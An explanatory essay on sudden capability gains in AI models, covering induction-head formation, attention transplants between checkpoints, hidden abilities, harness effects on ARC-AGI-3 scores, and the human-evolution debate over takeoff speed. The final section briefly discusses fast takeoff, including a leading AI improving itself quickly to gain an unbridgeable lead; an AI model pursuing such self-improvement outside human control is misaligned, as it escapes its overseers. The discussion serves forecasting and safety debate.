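Suppose a text contains a string of numbers and then starts to repeat it: "1 ... 9 1 ... 8". In the first copy, 8 came just before 9, so the next token should be "9". Two heads in different layers can work this out together:

1. A *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first 9 then also records that an 8 came before it.
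2. An *induction head* in a later layer, working at the final 8, gives most of its attention to the position that records a preceding 8. It finds the first 9 there and raises the probability of 9 as the next token.

With these steps, a model can continue any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens. Because the second head needs the first head's output, a standard transformer must have at least two attention layers to do this.

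*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that language models develop in-context learning in a short window early in training. Throughout training, the study measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in loss was less than 0.15 at first, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. This means that the probability a model gave to the correct 500th token rose from less than 1.2 times to about 1.5 times the probability it gave to the correct 50th. For a large model, the window covered perhaps 1–2% of training.

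On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model was better after the window at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads formed in the same window, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore removed them from small attention-only models, and almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. They also modified some models so that a head could use information from the previous token when scoring a position, which a previous-token head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability for the first time, and deeper models gained it earlier.

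The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 training snapshots for some models. Learning to combine layers might have produced both induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set of heads was responsible for learning tasks from examples in a prompt.

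### Why the change is abrupt

Training adjusts each part of a model according to how much the change would improve the model's predictions. A previous-token head contributes little to copying until a later head uses its output, and the later head can't work without that output, so both improve slowly at first.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let two parts have strengths *a* and *b*, let success be *s* = *ab*, and let training reduce the error (1 − *ab*)²/2. If the two parts start out equal, success changes at the rate

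ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The success rate stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and then levels off. If it starts at 0.01%, the rise to 1% takes about as long as the rise from 1% to 50%.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) proposes that sharp transitions are especially likely when an attention head must learn to use only a few positions in a text. In its experiments with small transformers, the time this sparse attention took to emerge followed power laws, and repetition in the training data made it emerge much sooner.

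An abrupt change can still be predictable. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training updates before induction heads form is roughly

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where *B* is the number of text sequences per update and *C* is the number of tokens in each. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for 16 sequences and 780 for 512. The larger batches need fewer updates but about nine times as much text. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and results were similar across three random starts. But models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed the heads.

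### Transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints

Jumps on particular tasks that depend on attention patterns happen at much less consistent times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random start. Most of these runs came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which found that language modelling was largely stable from one run to another, with some exceptions.

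The researchers gave every model the prompt "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" and looked for the first checkpoint, or saved copy, at which "9" was its most likely next token. Some of the smaller models never reached such a checkpoint. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

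In one run of a model with 410 million weights, the probability of "9" stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an accompanying article. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "sudden" here means within about 0.7% of training.

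To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for each head.
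3. They then replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential heads at once.

The earlier checkpoint kept its own weights, so the transplant changed where its heads got their information but not how they processed it. The researchers report that this brought back most of the ability, though they don't give a percentage. Recovery increased with the number of heads. On the copying prompt, two heads were enough for most of the gain. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread their attention roughly evenly.

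This looks like a completed ability, because the earlier checkpoint could use the right patterns as soon as it had them. But the transplanted patterns directed the model to the token it needed, so it only had to copy that token. The two checkpoints were also at most 1,000 steps apart, so we can't tell how long the rest of the model had been ready. Transplants into much earlier checkpoints would help answer that.

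Similar jumps occurred on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two names. On the name task, the new attention pattern corrected an old one. Before the jump, one attention head attended heavily to "John", and afterwards it attended mostly to "Mary", the right answer.

All of these models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were elementary. The main tests used a single prompt per task. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the largest model, the jumps came at different times. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 most influential heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The model evidently reused some of the same heads across prompts, but testing one prompt cannot show when it learned to copy in general. A test that averaged many prompts would probably show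 a more gradual rise.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model has separate mechanisms for carrying out a method and for selecting when to use it, and that it may learn the two at different rates. This may also explain why induction heads form at a predictable point in training, while the point at which a model succeeds on a given prompt is not predictable.

### Supplying the right pattern from the start

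Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so the researchers also trained models on two artificial tasks for which they did know it. In one, the model saw a row of 16 random bits and had to produce a second row. Each new bit had to show whether a particular set of the old bits, say the second, seventh and eleventh, contained an odd or even number of ones. This is easy to calculate once the model has learned which bits to use.

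Without help, the model learned in steps. Its loss stayed flat, then dropped when its heads found the right positions for one of the output bits. The task was hardest when each set contained about half the bits, which is also when there are the most possible sets. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

The researchers then added a bonus to every head's scores for the correct positions. With sets of eight bits, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus finished learning in under 1,000.

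The other task used rows of cells in which each cell's next value depended on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule varied, so the model had to infer it from earlier rows. When the rows were 512 cells long, the unaided model again made no progress in 10,000 steps, and the bonus again cut the training time to under 1,000 steps. With the bonus, the initial delay no longer depended on row length and was about 100 steps for both short and long rows.

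The transplants restored an ability to a nearly finished model, whereas the models in these experiments still had to learn everything except where to attend. They learned the rest quickly once their attention was in the right place. The researchers had chosen tasks in which finding the right positions was the main difficulty, so the size of the speed-up is weak evidence about ordinary language. The right positions were also fixed in both tasks, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text.

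The artificial tasks suggest why larger models learn such patterns sooner. Adding heads consistently helped, and the researchers think each head may search for the pattern separately. If each head had a 5% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed 34% of the time in a model with 8 heads and 96% of the time in a model with 64. Adding layers did not help with the bit task, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps.

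### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model's performance on a prompt can jump well after the model has gained the underlying ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small diffusion models similar to the one that learned colour last. They trained the models on synthetic images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue ones.

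With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. The researchers then tried two other ways of getting the same checkpoints to draw them. They either added or subtracted the numbers that represented a property, such as "blue", inside the model, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt by asking for a stronger blue than usual. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked much earlier, so the ability itself also seems to have appeared suddenly.

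For the runs that eventually responded to ordinary prompts, the researchers took the module that converts the prompt into internal numbers from the final model and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this module, checkpoints began to draw the right images at about the point in training where the other two methods started to work. The model could therefore already make the images by then, and later training mostly taught it to connect prompts to that ability. Similarly, the Dutch GPT-2 had useful layers but no way for Dutch text to reach them.

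Some models may never show a hidden ability when given ordinary prompts. A model that Park and colleagues trained on photographs of celebrities still could not draw women with hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps, although changing the model internally brought out the ability after about 500,000 steps. Apart from such tests with photographs, the evidence comes from simple synthetic images with two or three properties, and it is unclear how often language models have hidden abilities of this kind.

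In the image experiments, the hidden ability appeared at about the same time in every run, and only the response to ordinary prompts varied. Some of the random variation in timing between Pythia runs might likewise come from how well the prompt elicits the ability.

### Success that depends on the random start

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models hundreds of times to study how much luck affects the outcome. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models from 200 runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

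As the models grew, the most common score jumped abruptly from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Runs still split into low-scoring and high-scoring groups when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token, so exact-match scoring, the method at issue in the metric dispute, cannot fully explain the split.

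Developers usually train only one model at each size, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that a model scores 90% if it learns a skill and 5% if it does not, and that its chance of learning the skill rises steadily with size:

| Size | Chance of learning the skill | Average over many runs | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
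| 3 | 50% | 48% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

One in ten of the smallest models would have learned the skill, so someone who saw only the last column would be wrong to conclude that it requires a model of size 4. With these chances, 57% of such series would show one clean jump from 5% to 90%, but the jump would come at different sizes. Similarly, training runs of a single model size can each jump once, at different times, while the share of runs that have learned the skill rises gradually.

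Real thresholds also exist. In the addition task, one-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. These were the minimum sizes for learning the skill, but models had to be larger before most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch that many times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained each model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other about 25% or more. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher.

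Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so most of this jump came from learning to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Only the runs that scored well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Randomizing two parts of a trained model is also a poor substitute for training from scratch, because the model keeps the knowledge stored in its other parts.

A grammar task gave clearer evidence, because those models did start from scratch. They learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. The test used sentences for which only the correct rule gives the right answer. Most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut from the same data. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

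## The same model with and without a working memory

A language model's weights do not change while people use it. Anything it learns during a task has to stay in the text it receives at each step, so its working memory depends on which text the harness keeps. In 2026, several teams changed only the harness and measured how much the same models improved.

### Games without instructions

They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and waits for the player to move. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

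Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Their results also set the standard for AI systems. If a person near the middle of those who finished a level needed *h* actions, and a system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finished only the first of six levels could score at most 1/21, or 4.8%. A system that finished all six with twice the human number of actions would score 25%. Halving its actions would raise that to 100%, so the formula makes gains in efficiency look large. Only moves count as actions, and there is no limit on thinking time.

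Anyone can play and study 25 of the games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, so a score on them is not comparable with an official score.

### What the official harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this poor play to the harness. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

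A grid has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before finishing it.

A model can work out a deleted plan again from the moves it still sees, using more tokens. It can recover a dropped observation only from new input, as in Liu's theorem, so it has to repeat the experiment in the game, which uses up actions and lowers the score.

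OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

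Neither setting contains advice about the games, so restored memory probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is a completed ability, as defined in the first section, because Sol could infer rules but could not build on them. It is also a compute-equivalent gain, because the training had not changed and the same improvement would otherwise have required more training compute. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and it reports one result for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

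Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% would exaggerate the effect, because the 7.8% comes from the harder games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem when it ranks Sol's 38.3% above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, and the foundation does not use public games for verified scores.

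The official harness carried each reply forward to the next turn, so models could use their replies to remember things, but some did not. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that the reply would be carried forward. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so some of their very low scores may partly reflect an unclear instruction.

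### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI's test did not include the semi-private games. The foundation tested the newer GPT-6 Astra on them in September 2026, using two harnesses. The Standard harness provides limited memory by carrying forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter provides a much fuller memory by preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compacting long conversations.

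ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* leads with 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. Those are the best results for each, at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Gap in points |
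|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the Standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter, partly because the adapter scores had little room to improve. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for some of the missing memory, as one would expect if the model was reconstructing its earlier plans at every move. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none".

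More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves, with fewer calls to the model. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Constantin also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. This still very large difference has to come mostly from the models.

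Memory helps only a model that can use it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a run in which the foundation gave a model memory and tools for running code through a harness called OpenClaw. The model, which Karten's *Continual Harness* identifies as Claude Opus 4.7, scored 5.2% on the public games. This fits the product model, in which adding one part helps little while others are still weak.

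### Schema and the strategy of building a simulator

Schema, a harness from researchers at Impossible Research, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, gives a model a memory and also a method for using it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe four operations:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
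3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness plays those moves one at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction.

The program *P* takes its own record of the situation *z*, the current screen *o* and an action *a*, and returns a predicted screen *ô* and an updated record:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

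The program passes the check in the second step if its predictions match every recorded move. In one example, its predictions matched 138 of 139 moves, but it predicted that a key would stay orange when the key turned blue. The model added a rule about the object that changes colours, and in the replay the new version's predictions matched all 139.

The developers announced Schema in July 2026. In a passage that westurner quoted on the forum Hacker News, they claimed 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures depended on second attempts. Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and the developers kept the higher score. For Sol, the second attempt used maximum reasoning effort. A second attempt by the same model would also have helped under this rule, because it could raise a game's score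 but never lower it.

The later paper gives each model's score without help from another model. These scores are also self-reported and come from the public games. The coding harnesses in the table are Claude Code and Codex, general programming tools that let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
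| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

The same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic harness, without tools. Opus 4.8 reached only 86.1% alone, so Fable 5 probably contributed a good part of the 99% in July.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 with different parts of Schema removed, using the ten games that take people the most moves. The full version scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the rules were written in prose instead of as a program, to 62.3% without the replay check, and to 59.2% without the search. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped at a wrong prediction. In one level, the model had assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. Without the stop, it continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

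### The dispute over what the score measures

The foundation designed its leaderboard to show how close models are to general intelligence, which it defines as learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a model's score can reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote its harness. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

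*ARC-AGI-3* also reports an experiment in which researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion, but the first result shows that the model could read the grids and play well with the right strategy.

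OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings, and that the sensible settings are the ones customers use. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of capability, because Harding and Sharadin's narrow one leaves out the harness. The human testers could remember their earlier moves and plans, so a harness that deletes a model's plans may also make the comparison with them unfair.

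Chollet largely accepted this for memory. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He allowed general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Companies offer different settings, which makes their scores harder to compare, but he considered that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

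Schema is harder to classify under Chollet's rule. It contains no game-specific rules, but its developers introduced it on public games that they could study. They later ran a better check on 21 public games from DiG-bench, a set of text puzzles with hidden rules. At medium effort, Astra won 11 games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and 21 with Schema. The method therefore carried over to these puzzles, though it helped much less at maximum effort.

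### How much was memory and how much was strategy

GPT-5.6 Sol offers a rough way to separate the two, because it played the public games at maximum effort with increasingly elaborate software:

| Software around the model | Score | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| Codex, with notes and code | 62.3% | 24.0 |
| Schema | 96.7% | 34.4 |

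About 30% of the total gain came from restoring memory, 29% from general tools and 41% from Schema's method. These shares are approximate because the scores come from different sources: the first from the ARC Prize Foundation, the second from OpenAI and the last two from Schema's developers. The parts also depend on one another. A simulator, for example, is of little use to a model with no memory of it, so adding the parts in a different order would change the shares.

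The last row also overstates how much strategy people had to supply. In separate experiments with Codex, Sol at maximum effort finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline while keeping its understanding of the games only as text. A version that had to write a program and check it against the record scored even higher and also succeeded at lower effort. In research cited by Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, a harness called PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. PRO-LONG keeps a searchable log of everything that has happened. Zeng and colleagues note that models using it sometimes built simulators and searched them, though the harness didn't require it. These models could apparently come up with some of Schema's strategy themselves once they had a full record to work from.

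Hand-written strategy can even hurt performance. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning competition entry that runs a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Its makers found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. The entry also discards its oldest messages, so a harness can do comparatively well without a complete memory.

The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning did. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Astra may be another early case. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, was impressed but asked how robust the ability is.

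Astra's developers may also have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder raised that possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, and reported that Opus 5's gains on a private puzzle test were narrower. Such training could have raised Astra's scores with either harness, but it cannot by itself explain the gap of 36 to 60 points between the two harnesses, because both tests used the same weights.

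## Whether to expect a large late jump: human language and the case for gradual change

The jumps described so far happened in single systems, often with little effect on the wider field. Whether AI in general could make a large jump late in its development is harder to judge, because nobody can test it by experiment. People who argue about it rely mostly on human evolution, in which a fairly small change to the brain seems to have had enormous effects, and on the history of technology, in which progress has usually been gradual.

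### The argument from human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a small, late change in evolution produced such a large gain in ability, a small, late change to an AI system might too.

A detailed version of this argument appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

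1. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect on the world.
2. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many at a time, so the difference between the two brains can't consist of very many new parts.
3. Humans gained many abilities that evolution never selected for. Brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit other people could also handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear power plant.
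4. So a small change can turn a fairly narrow mind into a general one, and AI researchers may come across a change like that.

The percentages are rough impressions, and there is no agreed way to measure them. The argument also doesn't specify what changed. If the change was mainly a bigger brain, the equivalent in AI would be more hardware. AI Impacts doubts that this would produce a late surprise, because if extra hardware gave outsized returns, developers would probably already be using a great deal of it.

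### A missing gear or a secret sauce

*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page about this debate, distinguishes two kinds of late addition. A *secret sauce* is a huge conceptual breakthrough that makes AI far more capable. A *missing gear* is a small part that completes an otherwise finished machine.

Adding the new part to an older, weaker system could help distinguish a secret sauce from a missing gear. A secret sauce should still help a great deal, because it provides most of the capability by itself, while a missing gear should help very little, because its value in the product model depends on the other parts. The Dutch embeddings for GPT-2 were a missing gear, since they would have been useless without layers that had already learned to combine words.

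The difference also affects who could make the jump. A secret sauce could put a small team with one great idea ahead of everyone else. With a missing gear, one of several teams with nearly complete systems would probably find it first, and might be only days ahead. Yudkowsky has written that a seven-day lead could become unbridgeable if the leading AI improved itself quickly.

"Missing gear for intelligence" finds his writing ambiguous about which kind he expects. He has compared human culture to a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass but contribute far more than 2% of its performance, and gave feral children as an example of people who lack them. But he thought an AI could redevelop this cultural "software" fairly quickly, while the deep principles of how brains work would take much longer to discover, which sounds more like a secret sauce.

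He also saw a problem with applying the gear comparison to evolution. An engineer can build a machine that does nothing until the last gear goes in, but natural selection favours parts that are useful at the time. The other parts of the human brain must therefore have been useful before the last change, just as GPT-2's layers were useful for predicting English.

Yudkowsky suggested that the last change might have been either an improvement in the brain's ability to model or control itself, or a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, that directed existing brainpower at new subjects. If it was a change in motivation, he would not expect a similar jump in AI, but would expect AI to be more effective at early stages than human history suggests, presumably because developers can point a system at any subject from the start.

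Differences between people provide some further evidence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer quoted on the same wiki page, argued that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built very much like a typical professor's, without separate improvements to many different parts. He therefore speculated that a few design changes might produce a similar gain in AI. This supports the idea that small changes can have large effects, but it is not evidence for any particular missing part, because von Neumann's advantage could have come from many slight differences.

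### Language as a single mutation

Language is an obvious candidate for the late addition. The boldest account comes from Robert Berwick, a computer scientist, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They argue that human language rests on one mental operation, called Merge, which takes two items and combines them into a new one:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Merging "the" with "apple" gives {the, apple}, and merging that with "ate" gives {ate, {the, apple}}. Because each result can be merged again, this one operation can build sentences of any length.

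*Language evolution and complexity considerations*, a paper critical of Berwick and Chomsky, summarizes their evolutionary argument. Roughly 100,000 years ago, after anatomically modern humans had appeared but before a single group left Africa, people began to make and use symbols on an unprecedented scale. Berwick and Chomsky argue that this happened too quickly for evolution to have taken several steps. They also argue that Merge has no smaller parts, so nobody could have had half of it. They conclude that a single genetic change gave Merge to one person or a very small number of people.

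The paper replies that each of these claims depends on the others and that several are doubtful. Growing evidence suggests that our species evolved in several steps and in several groups, which weakens the case for one sudden leap. The paper also disputes the argument that Merge must have evolved in one step because it has no parts. An operation can be simple to write down but complicated to build. For example, addition takes one symbol on paper, but a circuit that adds two numbers needs many components.

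de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, examined the odds. They found that a mutation with a huge benefit is much more likely to spread if it occurs, but so much less likely to occur that several mutations with smaller benefits are the better bet.

A standard approximation in population genetics illustrates the trade-off. If a new mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s*, its chance of eventually spreading through a large population is about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% benefit has about a 2% chance, and one with a 10% benefit a little under 20%. If mutations with a 10% benefit were a hundred times rarer than those with a 1% benefit, the 1% mutations would spread about ten times as often.

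These replies make it unlikely that a single mutation produced language, but they weaken the broader argument from evolution less. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is equally large whether it took one mutation or fifty. A series of small changes can also have a sudden effect if none of them achieves much until the last one is in place. However, the more changes language required, the less reason there is to think that AI is only one part away from a similar leap.

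Evolutionary history is also a poor guide to how minds work. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a 2014 article, says that evolutionary history can suggest hypotheses about mental mechanisms, but that these have often turned out to be false or misleading. Inferring the design of AI from the history of human brains is even less certain because it requires a further step.

### Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different"

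Nobody can add language to the brain of an early human and measure the result, but psychologists have done something distantly similar by teaching symbols to chimpanzees.

In the main test, an animal must match one relation with another. For instance, a chimpanzee sees two identical apples and must choose between a pair of identical bottles and a pair made up of a cork and a spoon. The bottles are correct because they match each other, as the apples do. Matching the objects themselves doesn't help, because neither choice includes an apple.

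David Premack had taught some chimpanzees a language in which pieces of plastic stood for words. These chimpanzees could solve such problems, while chimpanzees without language training failed, although both groups could match an apple with an apple. This made it look as if language had given the trained chimpanzees a new kind of thought.

Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) tested that explanation in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*. They compared three chimpanzees that had no language training with Sarah, who had language training and had practised analogies. All four performed about equally well. The researchers concluded that the earlier difference came from experience with arbitrary tokens that always went with the same abstract relation, "and not language per se".

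*Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, a 2024 paper, describes how tokens might help. The chimpanzees learned to associate one coloured token with sameness and another with difference, and these tokens "functioned like words". Suppose a blue token means "same". A chimpanzee can then think of blue when it sees two apples, and again when it sees two bottles. To compare the two relations, it only has to match blue with blue, which is the easy kind of problem that untrained chimpanzees can already solve.

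If this explanation is right, the case is a good example of a completed ability. The token only turns a relation into something the animal's existing skills can work on, much as Dutch embeddings turned Dutch text into something GPT-2's layers could use. It contains no information about apples, bottles or how to compare things.

The evidence has two weaknesses, though. Only four animals took part, and learning the tokens also gave them practice in noticing whether things were the same. That practice may have taught them something they would have used even without the tokens.

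Tokens also don't seem to be necessary. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes a study in which Roger Thompson, one of the researchers in the chimpanzee study, and Joël Fagot gave a similar task to 29 baboons. They concluded that animals can perceive such analogies without language. Symbols may therefore make the ability easier to reach rather than create it.

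Even with tokens, the chimpanzees gained only one skill, far short of the range of human abilities. Supplying a missing component should have little effect when the other components are weak, so this result fits the idea that language mattered for humans because it came on top of other changes. The result is equally consistent with symbols never having been the main difference between humans and chimpanzees.

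### What evolution was selecting for

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave an influential reply to the argument from evolution. Christiano argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for science or engineering, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a long time. A trait that selection has ignored can change very quickly, while one under steady selection tends to change gradually.

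AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at making their systems useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve more smoothly than technological skill did in our ancestors. AI Impacts similarly argues that it is unclear whether humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids at what evolution was selecting for, the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. If someone had selected for human-like achievement all along, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

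Yudkowsky thinks Christiano sets aside the one known case without explaining it. In his view, Christiano gave a reason why the past might not repeat itself but didn't explain how ability grows with effort when people do the selecting. Yudkowsky also argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still shows that some designs gain many abilities at once from a small change. He concedes that current AI may follow a more gradual path, because models trained on huge datasets pick up many shallow patterns, which lets them cover a wide range of tasks before they have any deep general ability.

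*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, asks whether simple changes would have given other animals a culture, and whether AI researchers would find the equivalent changes in their own systems. Its author called the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition.

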